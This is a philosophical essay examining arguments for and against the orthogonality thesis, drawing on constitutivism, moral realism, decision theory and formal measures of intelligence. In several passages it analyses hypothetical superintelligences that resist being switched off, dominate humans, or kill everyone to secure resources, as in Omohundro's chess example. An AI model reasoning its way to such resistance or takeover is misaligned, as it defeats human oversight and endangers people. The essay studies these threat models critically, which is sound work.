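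Course notes from Pomona College (2021) show how he defended the fourth step. Suppose a man thinks he has these rights only because he is American. He would then have to accept that he would lack them if he were not. But he needs freedom and well-being to pursue his purposes whatever his nationality, so he must claim the rights as an agent.

If the agent really has a right, and has it for that reason, the extension to other agents looks sound. The problem is the earlier step from needing something to having a right to it. In the Pomona notes, the defence of this step is roughly that if I deny that I have a right to freedom, I admit that I may be without it, which contradicts my earlier claim that I must have it. But "must" and "may" seem to be used in different senses here. "Must" means that the agent can't get what it wants without freedom, while "may" means that taking its freedom away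 wouldn't wrong it. Both can be true at once. Two mining companies may each need the same deposit to survive, and neither has to think that the other ought to give way.

Without the claim to a right, consistency requires much less. A paperclip maximizer that needs its freedom must admit that human beings need theirs and don't want the maximizer to interfere with them. It can admit this and still pursue its goal. Gewirth's argument matters outside moral philosophy because, as Armstrong reports in *General purpose intelligence*, A. Kornai has proposed it as a starting point for work on the morality of AI. If the argument worked, any machine rational enough to follow it would have to respect people's freedom and well-being.

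### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith's version begins with the idea that some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of success. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar steals without getting caught, but no pebble is better than another at being a pebble. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (Smith 2013), he argues that agents have such a standard too.

1. A good agent knows the world it lives in and satisfies its final desires. An ideal agent would do both as well as possible in any circumstances, including those in which it wanted different things.
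2. Some desires bring these abilities into conflict. A man who wants to believe that his business is sound, whether or not it is, can satisfy that desire only by interfering with his own knowledge.
3. A stronger desire not to interfere with one's own knowledge would remove the conflict, so an ideal agent has that desire.
4. An ideal agent also wants to protect its later self's ability to know things and get what it wants.
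5. It would be arbitrary to stop at oneself. An ideal agent therefore wants to help everyone have these abilities and not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

Smith adds that people have reason to want whatever their ideal counterparts would want. So by his account, someone who tortures a baby for fun lacks a desire that he has reason to have, whereas Hume could not accuse him of any failure of reason. Smith also derives more ordinary duties, such as keeping a promise. A young man who promises to meet a friend at the cinema and doesn't turn up has given her a false belief and kept her from spending the evening in some better way.

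Smith uses an argument from symmetry to get from oneself to other people. I have direct control over my present beliefs and desires, but not over those I will have next year. In that respect my later self is like another person. If an ideal agent has to look after its later self, it has to look after other people too.

A planner's later self, though, will normally carry on with its project, while other people may try to stop it. A paperclip maximizer should keep its future self well informed, because that will lead to more paperclips. It has no such reason to help people who want to switch it off. The third step is also doubtful for a machine like this. It has no wish to believe anything in particular, so it doesn't need a stronger desire to keep its beliefs accurate. Smith would reply that an ideal agent has to cope with any desires it might have had. That may be a reasonable standard for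 ideal agents, but a machine can be superb at pursuing one goal without being equally ready to pursue others.

Smith has since added another argument. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he expected ideal reasoners to converge on the same desires by arguing with each other. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024), he says his case for this failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who study each other's premises carefully. One becomes a utilitarian, and the other concludes that morality rests on principles people can justify to one another. Smith would have to know already which desires are correct to show that either has reasoned badly.

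Smith's new argument is about robustness. A Humean ideal agent can easily fail to do what it has most reason to do, because its later desires may conflict with its present ones and other agents may get in its way. It would be more robust if it wanted to help people and not interfere with them, and if everyone around it were an ideal agent with the same desires. Smith thinks this makes his conception of an ideal agent better than the Humean one.

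Smith notes that a Humean agent could also protect itself by being powerful enough to dominate everyone else. He calls this fragile, because the agent might easily have been weaker. A superintelligence might not have that problem. It would also live among humans, who are not ideal agents and could not be relied on to leave it alone, so domination might be its more robust strategy.

If Korsgaard, Gewirth or Smith were right, rational agents could not have certain immoral goals, so rationality would be value-laden in the moral sense. Without the step from one's own agency to other people's, each argument shows only that a rational agent values its own agency. A paperclip maximizer already does that, since it can't make many paperclips if it can't act. The arguments might still exclude a final goal such as being helpless, but this is close to the exceptions Bostrom and Armstrong already allow.

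### Why be an agent?

In 2006, the philosopher David Enoch raised an objection that applies even if every step of these arguments is sound. Suppose Korsgaard has shown that nobody counts as an agent without aiming at what she calls self-constitution, roughly the work of making oneself into a unified agent. Enoch imagines someone who is unmoved by this. He says people can classify him and his movements however they like, and that perhaps he is not an agent and nothing he does is an action. In a passage that Ferrero quotes, he declares himself "perfectly happy being a shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks that aim. He performs "shmactions", which are actions without the aim. He asks why he should care about being an agent.

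Enoch argues that the norms of agency bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that this reason can't come from the norms themselves. Similarly, the rules of chess determine how a bishop moves, but they don't give anyone a reason to play. Someone who pushes the pieces around for fun is not playing chess, and has done nothing wrong. If he ought to be playing, the reason has to come from outside the game. If Enoch is right, constitutivism can't explain the source of every norm, because it depends on one it hasn't explained.

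Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it covers everything people do on purpose, including playing chess, quitting, and deciding whether to start again. Second, it is "closed" under reflection. A player can stop playing chess to consider whether it is worth the time, but anyone considering whether agency is worthwhile is weighing reasons, and so is still acting as an agent. Even a person deciding whether to commit suicide is exercising agency. So a shmagent who demands a reason to be an agent is already exercising agency by asking, and is not as indifferent to reasons as he pretends.

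This is a good answer to someone who raises the objection in a seminar. In *Shmagency Revisited* (2011), Enoch answered that being unable to escape something does not give it authority. A prisoner forced to play chess every day can't avoid the game, but this gives him no reason to want to win. Ferrero himself warns that agents who reflect on agency may not find that it justifies itself. He also deliberately limits his defence and doesn't try to show that any substantive norms follow from agency.

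The objection has special force for artificial systems, because they don't have to ask for reasons. Ferrero's reply works against a shmagent who takes part in the argument. He grants that some things could be wholly indifferent to the norms of agency, but says they pose no problem for constitutivism because they are not asking anyone for reasons. That may be true for moral philosophy, but such a machine would be just as dangerous to the people who had to live with it, even if a constitutivist could say that it was not really acting. Armstrong remarks that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to prevent the explosion because people will die, and wonders whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently.

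The orthogonality thesis is about skill, so it covers an effective shmagent as well as an agent. Smith counts kangaroos and great white sharks as agents, but thinks they have no reasons that could justify what they do, because they can't think of themselves as open to criticism. A machine might have the same limitation and still be far better than a shark at getting what it wants.

Constitutivists could respond that the richer kind of agency makes a planner more skilful, because a planner that could never reconsider its projects would waste years on failing ones. But a paperclip maximizer can reconsider whether to keep running a failing mine without reconsidering its goal of making paperclips.

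What follows from constitutivism therefore depends on how much it includes in agency. If being an agent only requires choosing effective means to one's goals, every capable machine is an agent, but nothing follows about how it must treat people. If being an agent also requires valuing humanity, morality does follow, but a machine could be capable without being an agent.

### Finding out what is worth pursuing

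Perhaps a superintelligence would discover that paperclips are not worth making, whether or not the norms of agency bind it. The online post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues for this from premises like Häggström's, but it claims only that intelligence tends to lead to moral knowledge, and that moral knowledge tends to motivate.

This makes the premises easier to believe but weakens the conclusion to the claim that superintelligent agents will probably be moral. The post concedes that the argument doesn't refute Yudkowsky's weak form of the thesis. A comment on the post adds that several slight tendencies may not make a moral superintelligence likely, since other influences could outweigh them.

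The best case for moral discovery compares ethics with other subjects that people can't study by observation alone. A machine capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus, and it would know that no bachelor is married. If it could work out truths like these, it could presumably also work out that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. Defenders of orthogonality often say that they can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer. But one can also imagine a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution, and a few exist, yet nobody expects a superintelligence to reject it.

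The warning about imagination is fair, though Armstrong's argument about a society with a million years to build such a machine doesn't depend on imagination alone. The comparison with calculus is less convincing, because neither logic nor experience would expose the maximizer's supposed mistake. Someone who believes in married bachelors contradicts himself, and an engineer who gets her calculus wrong will eventually build a bridge that collapses. But a maximizer that treats paperclips as worth making need not contradict itself, and that judgment won't make its furnaces fail.

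A defender of moral discovery can reply that, besides removing contradictions, reasoning lets people grasp new truths, as when someone who at first saw nothing wrong with the Tuesday man's indifference comes to see that it is absurd. Moral knowledge may grow this way. But Shinger and Shcanlon both reason superbly, and both believe they have grasped the truth about morality. Since they can't both be right, at least one of them is wrong despite excellent reasoning. A machine would therefore need something besides excellent reasoning, perhaps roughly the right moral beliefs to start from, which a paperclip maximizer might not have.

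Some people hope that a being that had felt pleasure might see directly that pleasure was good, whatever it had wanted before. This would only work for a machine that could feel pleasure. Even then, it might conclude only that its own pleasure was worth having. To care about human pleasure too, it would have to take the same step from itself to others that causes trouble for Korsgaard, Gewirth and Smith.

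The human record gives this route little support. Armstrong observes that great scientists have ranged from the humanitarian, such as Darwin, to the vindictive, such as Newton, and that some, such as the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, were capable of real evil. Both were committed Nazis. Even if most academics who embraced Nazism were second-rate, Lenard had won a Nobel Prize and mathematicians still study Teichmüller's ideas. This evidence is limited, however, because the difference in intelligence between Lenard and an average person may be tiny compared with that between Lenard and a superintelligence.

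A superintelligence might also discover something that no human has thought of. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) suggests that machines trying to understand the universe might find a God or a cosmic purpose, and that this knowledge might lead every rational agent to abandon its earlier desires. Since machines can reprogram themselves, they might change much more than people would. The post warns against assuming that machines with the correct values would be friendly to us.

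That warning shows that a machine's moral discoveries might not make people safer. If the machine discovered that cruelty was wrong and this changed what it wanted, the argument would establish that rationality is value-laden in the moral sense. If it discovered a cosmic purpose in which people played no part, good reasoning would still rule out paperclips as a final goal, but rationality would be value-laden only in the ends sense. Both results require the discovery to motivate the machine, so the doubts about moral internalism apply here too. A machine that expected the discovery to change its goal might also have a reason not to look for it.

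### Chalmers on Hume and Kant

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered what the dispute between Hume and Kant would mean for an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which then design better ones. If Hume was right, a machine could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was. Designers might then try to give the first machines good values and have them pass those values on. If Kant was right, later machines might reject their inherited values as irrational.

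Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. Chalmers reasoned that if this is true, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign. He thought people would find it harder to control what later machines valued, but those values might be better than the ones people had chosen.

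Chalmers had several doubts about this. Greater intelligence might not bring greater rationality, or Kant's idea of rationality might already include morality. In either case, a machine could become more intelligent without becoming more rational in Kant's sense. And even if intelligence did affect values, it might not make them more moral. Chalmers said he sympathized more with Hume but could not be certain.

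A Humean design keeps goals separate from reasoning about facts and means. Chalmers thought such designs were certainly possible, at least for limited systems, but that it was not obvious that all AI systems would have one or that it would be an effective way to build AI. A Kantian could therefore argue that the separation works in a simple program but might hinder a more general intelligence. That alone would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which Armstrong defends even for minds without such a separation.

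## Does decision theory depend on judgments about what it is reasonable to want?

Decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, gives the most exact account of how goals and reasoning combine in a Humean design of the kind Chalmers described. Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, argues that if Humeans are right about practical rationality, decision theory must play a very large part in their account of it. If decision theory depended on judgments about what it is reasonable to want, even the Humean account of good reasoning would contain values. A critic of the orthogonality thesis could then ask whether those values rule out a goal such as making paperclips.

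### Expected utility

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, considers someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. She thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, so her probability that it will hold is 0.8. Suppose an afternoon's skating is worth 1 to her, a soaking is worth −1, and staying on the bank is worth 0. These numbers are utilities, which measure how much she wants each outcome. The expected utility of skating is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

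0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

Staying on the bank has an expected utility of 0, so she should skate. If she minded getting wet five times as much, the expected utility of skating would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and she should stay on the bank. The calculation doesn't determine how much she should mind getting wet.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to get such numbers from an agent's preferences. Suppose someone's favourite holiday is Rome, with a utility of 1, and her least favourite is staying at home, with a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a week in the mountains and a lottery with a 70% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of home, the mountains have a utility of 0.7. The method works for any agent whose preferences satisfy five axioms, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists by name:

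- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in the agent's preferences, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery with A as one of its prizes to the same lottery with B in A's place.
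- Reduction: the agent cares about the overall probability of each prize, and not about how many stages the lottery has.

An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. None of the axioms depends on what A, B and C are, so Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, can replace "prefers" with "is better than", which he thinks satisfies them more closely than people's actual preferences do. The relation "leads to more paperclips on average than" satisfies them too, since it only compares numbers. A paperclip maximizer would therefore be fully consistent by this standard, unlike most people.

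### Maurice's holidays

Broome also thinks the axioms are less neutral than they look. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he argues against the moderate Humean, who holds that reason can condemn inconsistent patterns of preference but not any single preference. An extreme Humean would allow inconsistent patterns too.

Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences are cyclic, so they violate transitivity. They also appear to cost him money. If he plans to stay home, he will pay a pound to go mountaineering instead, another to switch to Rome, and a third to switch back to staying home. He then has his original plan and three pounds less.

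Maurice replies that there are really four outcomes, because staying at home makes him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. From best to worst, he ranks them as home after refusing Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home after refusing mountaineering. Utilities of 10, 8, 4 and 2 would represent this ranking, so his preferences are no longer circular. The three pounds may even have bought him a week at home without the shame.

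Broome's objection is that anyone could do the same. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moderate Humean holds that reason forbids some patterns of preference but no preference taken by itself.
2. Anyone whose preferences seem to go in a circle can divide the outcomes more finely, as Maurice did, until the circle disappears.
3. So transitivity forbids nothing unless reason limits which differences between outcomes can matter.
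4. Any such limit implies that it is irrational to prefer one outcome to another when they differ only in some trivial way.
5. That condemns a preference taken by itself, which a moderate Humean can't do.
6. So a moderate Humean must either become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

Even after Maurice divides the outcomes, transitivity still requires him to rank staying home after refusing Rome above mountaineering, for example. But he could never face that choice, because he can stay home after refusing Rome only when the alternative is Rome. Broome calls a preference "practical" if a person could actually face a choice between the two options, and he thinks the moderate Humean leaves practical preferences unconstrained.

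Broome suggests two possible limits. The first treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets Maurice distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in that way. Both depend on a judgment about what it is rational to prefer.

The same problem arises for machines. Suppose a broken robot only twitches, and each outcome is a complete history of its movements. A utility function that assigns 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to every other makes the robot a perfect maximizer of expected utility, but nobody learns anything from hearing that this history was its final goal. Anyone who attributes a final goal to a machine therefore needs some limit on which outcomes count as different, but can choose a limit that helps predict what the machine will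 do. Saying that a machine wants paperclips helps predict what it will do when it runs out of steel, whether or not paperclips are reasonable to want.

### What does Maurice care about?

Humeans can resist Broome's fourth step by appealing to what Maurice cares about. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) discusses one such reply from Dreier, who would ask Maurice whether he minds how staying at home compares with the alternative he refused. Maurice's preferences are rational if he does mind, and irrational if he never noticed the circle in his preferences or noticed it but didn't care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home.

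Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer staying at home after refusing Rome to going mountaineering, if he could somehow choose between them. Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing, and loves Rome even more, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences seem reasonable, yet she would fail Dreier's test, because she prefers skiing to staying at home whatever else was on offer. A Humean could respond by testing every comparison that might explain her choices. Mamou thinks this is far too demanding, because people would have to consider a long list of impossible choices before they could defend an ordinary choice.

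Mamou's own reply is that decision theory assumes a description of the problem that already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice is irrational if the three-outcome description is complete, but not if the four-outcome one is. They can't both be complete, and choosing between them requires some other theory. Mamou illustrates this with a well-known experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. Most participants preferred a program that would save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. But when the first program was described as one under which 400 people would die, most preferred the gamble. They were inconsistent only if being saved and not dying were the same outcome to them.

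Moving the problem to another theory doesn't solve it, as Mamou partly admits. The paper leaves open whether reason can criticize preferences before anyone has turned them into a decision problem. But the other theory could describe people's psychology without judging which preferences are reasonable. If Maurice really fears looking like a coward, we should expect him to mind refusing the mountains much less when nobody will find out about the invitation, and to dislike backing out of a dare. His friends can check both predictions without deciding whether cowardice is worth worrying about.

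Broome could answer that a Humean still has to let people care about anything, so any circle of choices would be rational for somebody. That seems true, but transitivity would still forbid most circles for any given person. Someone who cares only about the weather can't defend a circle of choices by mentioning cowardice. A machine that cares only about the number of paperclips can't consistently prefer 20 to 10, 30 to 20 and 10 to 30. For those preferences to be consistent, it would have to care about something besides the number, which would give it a different final goal.

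Even if Broome is right that reason must limit which differences can matter, the limits can't be very strict. In an example Mamou takes from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit, and the host eats the other. The guest prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one. Only a very odd account of reason would condemn this, so it must sometimes be reasonable to care about what one has refused.

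The limits would have to rule out caring about smaller differences than that, such as which shoe the guest was wearing on the left foot, or perhaps whether a pain falls on a future Tuesday. A ban on caring about shoes would stop someone from defending every circle of choices by citing a difference in shoes. It would also refute the claim that no preference is irrational in itself. But it wouldn't rule out the paperclip maximizer's preference, since the difference between a world with a trillion paperclips and a world with none is hard to call trivial, even if it isn't worth having.

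### How sure is sure enough?

Calculating expected utility requires probabilities as well as preferences, and values might enter through the probabilities. Putnam argued that scientists rely on values when they choose among theories that fit the same data. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they rely on values when they decide that the evidence for a theory is strong enough.

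Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments in the scientific work itself. He thought the usual arguments for values in science were weak. For example, some people point out that scientists choose which problems to study, but one can reply that this choice comes before the work. In the work itself, scientists accept or reject hypotheses, and evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. So they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense". We want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison before we accept that it doesn't, but we can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

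Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk. We can use expected utility to calculate exactly how sure someone needs to be before acting on a hypothesis. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, c1 the loss from acting on it if it is false, and c2 the loss from not acting on it if it is true.

- Expected cost of acting: (1 − p) × c1
- Expected cost of not acting: p × c2

Acting is better when (1 − p) × c1 is less than p × c2. Rearranging this gives

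p > c1 / (c1 + c2)

If selling a poisonous drug would be 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the company should sell the drug only if the probability that it is safe is above 0.99. If the two errors would be equally bad for a batch of belt buckles, a probability above 0.5 is enough.

Jeffrey accepted that these decisions involve values but denied that scientists have to make them. Suppose that tests on a batch of polio vaccine make it 95% likely that the batch contains no live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children might need a probability above 99%, while a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys might need only 80%. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis that the batch is safe, the doctor gets bad advice, and if the scientist rejects it, the vet does. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the 95% probability and let the doctor and the vet each weigh how bad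 a mistake would be.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, and must have judged the evidence for it strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, and it doesn't look much like real science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

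Rudner's side of this dispute probably fits real machines better. A machine with limited time has to stop checking its sensors at some point and act, and when it should stop depends on how bad a mistake would be. But a paperclip maximizer can judge that as well as anyone, by counting the paperclips it would lose. Suppose a new alloy might damage its furnaces. If using a bad alloy would lose it 99 million paperclips and refusing a good one would lose it 1 million, it should use the alloy only if it is more than 99% sure that the alloy is safe. It needs the same degree of certainty as the drug company, by the same calculation.

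The maximizer would be far more reckless with the drug. If poisoning people didn't reduce the number of paperclips it could make, c1 and the threshold would both be 0, and it would sell the drug for a profit however strong the evidence of poison. If the victims' families might destroy its factories in retaliation, c1 would rise again. The maximizer could still be just as good at estimating how likely the drug is to kill. *Inductive Risk* quotes a more openly ethical version of Rudner's argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who says that scientists should weigh the potential social and ethical consequences of error. The maximizer would violate that norm, but the fault would be in what it cares about rather than in its knowledge of chemistry.

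### Attitudes to risk

Two agents can agree about every probability and want the same thing but still choose differently. Suppose a machine can make 40 paperclips for certain or take a gamble with a 50% chance of making 100 and otherwise none. If each paperclip is worth as much as the last, the gamble has an expected utility of 50, so the axioms require the machine to take it. A more cautious machine might prefer the certain 40.

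The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that such caution can be rational. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, an agent starts from the worst outcome and asks how much the chance of something better should count. If a gamble gives a good outcome with probability p and a bad one otherwise, its value is

utility of the bad outcome + r(p) × (utility of the good outcome − utility of the bad outcome)

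The function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance counts as only 0.25, and the gamble is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25 instead of 50, so the cautious machine takes the 40. Squaring the probability has the same effect as running the gamble twice and keeping the worse result, which would be 100 only a quarter of the time.

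One could explain the same caution without a new theory by supposing that the machine values each extra paperclip less than the last. If the utility of a number of paperclips is its square root, 100 paperclips have a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5. A certain 25 paperclips also have a utility of 5, so the machine again values the two options equally. Both explanations fit this choice, but a second choice can distinguish them. Suppose a coin toss first determines whether the machine receives 100 paperclips or faces the original choice, and the machine must decide in advance what it would choose.

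- If it plans to take the certain 40, it has a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of 40. With r(p) = p², this is worth 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 55.
- If it plans to take the gamble, it has a 75% chance of 100 and a 25% chance of none. This is worth 0.5625 × 100 = 56.25.

So the cautious machine now prefers the gamble, although it preferred the 40 before. This violates the independence axiom, and no assignment of utilities to 0, 40 and 100 paperclips makes both choices maximize expected utility. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends agents like this against the philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who argue that only maximizers of expected utility are rational. Pettigrew also argues that ordinary expected utility can capture these agents' preferences. Someone might do this as Maurice did, by counting "no paperclips after refusing a certain 40" as a separate, worse outcome.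 That would bring back Broome's question about which differences can matter.

Whichever side is right about rationality, the function r is a kind of value that neither the goal nor the evidence determines. To build a machine that would never risk the paperclips it already had, a designer could set r(p) to zero for every p below 1, so that only the worst possible outcome counted. But r can be applied to any goal. A charity could use r(p) = p² to compare vaccination programs, and a paperclip maximizer could use the same function to compare factories.

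Caution might still make the maximizer less capable, since taking the certain 40 a thousand times yields 40,000 paperclips, while taking the gamble a thousand times yields about 50,000 on average. But a machine with r(p) = p² could avoid most of that loss by treating the thousand gambles as a single decision. Wins and losses would nearly balance out over the series, so the machine would value it at about 49,100 paperclips and choose it over the certain 40,000. A machine that made each choice separately would lose more, but so would a charity that chose the same way.

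### Measuring intelligence

Values might also enter when someone decides what counts as intelligence. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define it in a way that would apply to any possible machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses their measure to give its notion of superintelligence a formal basis. The measure is

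Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which could be a game of chess or a whole simulated world. The environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

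The formula doesn't include the agent's own values, because the rewards in each environment set the goal. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) remarks that the formula endorses the orthogonality thesis by treating intelligence as separable from goals. A defender of orthogonality therefore can't use the formula as independent evidence, but can use it to answer a critic who thinks general skill can't even be defined without judging the ends it serves.

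Legg and Hutter's formula for measuring intelligence may underrate a machine with strong goals of its own. A paperclip maximizer in a maze might ignore the rewards for finding the exit and score very low, even though it could easily have solved the maze. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. Such a system could reward making paperclips as easily as any other outcome.

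The choice of weights is less neutral. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Their example is a test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. People who write intelligence tests treat 10 as correct because they expect simple patterns to continue. An agent with the same expectation will do well in simple environments, so it will score higher on a measure that gives those environments more weight.

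Several critics doubt that this is a neutral way to add up performance. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that any such weights assume that different environments can be compared and combined into a single score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports testing decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, although nearly all environments are more complex.

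The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it, called the reference machine. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing this machine could change which of two agents counted as more intelligent, but they expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents and simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), however, showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that an unlucky choice of machine can make even AIXI, the ideal agent that maximizes the score, behave very badly.

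The problem arises when an agent acts rather than only predicts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes when an agent only predicts a sequence. A predictor sees the right answer whether or not it guessed correctly. But suppose the shortest programs on some machine describe worlds in which pressing any button except the first ends all reward forever. An agent using this machine might never press the second button, and so would never discover that it was harmless. One could insist on a simple reference machine, but would then need another machine to measure its simplicity.

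A measure of intelligence therefore can't avoid some judgment about which environments matter. This judgment gives more weight to skill at pursuing simple goals, because the rule for giving rewards is part of the environment's program. If a reward for treating miners fairly takes 30 more bits to describe than a reward for making paperclips, the fairness environment gets about a billionth of the paperclip environment's weight, other things being equal, so if anything the measure favours agents that are good at making paperclips.

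Someone could instead choose weights that favoured environments that rewarded kindness. A machine would then need to act kindly there to get a high score, but it could do so for the reward, without caring about kindness itself.

### Broome's limits and paperclips

The severity of mistakes, attitudes to risk and the weights given to environments are all compatible with any final goal an agent could coherently pursue. Only Broome's limits concern what an agent may want for its own sake. If they are correct, decision theory depends on some judgments about what it is reasonable to want, and rationality is value-laden in the ends sense.

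But these limits would rule out the paperclip maximizer only if they implied that a difference in the number of paperclips is never a good enough reason to prefer one world to another. Broome's argument doesn't support limits that strong, because even much weaker limits would let transitivity rule out many combinations of preferences.

Even the strong version would not make the maximizer less capable. Its preferences would still be transitive, so nobody could take its money through a cycle of trades, as they might take Maurice's.

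## Does general intelligence include the ability to revise one's goals?

Decision theory takes an agent's goals as given. People sometimes ask whether they want the right things, and a few give up a career or a religion as a result. A machine that matched people at every mental task could presumably ask the same question. If asking it tended to dislodge goals like making paperclips, a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous might give up its dangerous goals.

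### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, build an objection on this idea. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI threatens human survival roughly as follows:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and it would escape their control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

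They think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The first is true of general intelligence, the kind people have, but at a much higher level. The second is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid. One could treat instrumental intelligence as part of general intelligence, but they reply that the second premise would then hold only for that part.

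A chess program that models only the game can beat every human player without threatening anyone. In a scenario that Müller and Cannon take from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, a computer told to play chess as well as possible works out that it needs more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and may conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to get them. This machine is dangerous because it reasons about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon compare the first machine to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, and the second to a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no principled reason why a machine that can step back from chess far enough to think about power stations would not step back further and ask whether winning at chess matters.

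Their example of the general suggests one, though. She gives up the battle to win the war, so her wider view serves an aim she never questions. Similarly, thinking about power stations helps the computer win at chess, but wondering whether chess matters normally doesn't. A machine could consider everything relevant to its goal without ever having a reason to doubt the goal.

### Four options

Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. People who worry about AI allow this machine to think that it can't win if someone switches it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they seem to bar it from thinking that killing all humans is bad, that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and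 Cannon find this selection arbitrary, and consider four ways to defend it:

1. The machine could not reflect on its goals.
2. It could reflect on them, but would not.
3. It would reflect on them, but never revise them.
4. It would revise them, but not act on the new ones.

Some argue that general intelligence includes the ability to revise one's goals because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that a general intelligence can do these things, but not that every general intelligence must. The orthogonality thesis requires only that some don't.

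Häggström agrees with them about the first and last options. A superintelligence outdoes people in virtually every domain, including ethical reflection, so it must be able to reflect on its goals. On the last option, researchers call something an AI's goal because the AI acts towards it, so a goal it adopted and then ignored would not be its goal. He is less certain about the second option. The machine would constantly reconsider its instrumental goals, but how often it would reconsider its final goal is an open question, and may depend on its design. He relies on the third option, arguing that the machine would rarely or never revise its final goal.

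He also denies that the selection of thoughts is arbitrary, because being able to consider a claim differs from being led to accept it. Anyone can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence makes people less likely to accept it. The Go machine can also consider whether killing all humans has "negative utility". If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false and the machine will reject it. If it means less pleasure and more pain, the machine can accept the claim and still pursue wins at Go, unless a strong form of moral internalism is true.

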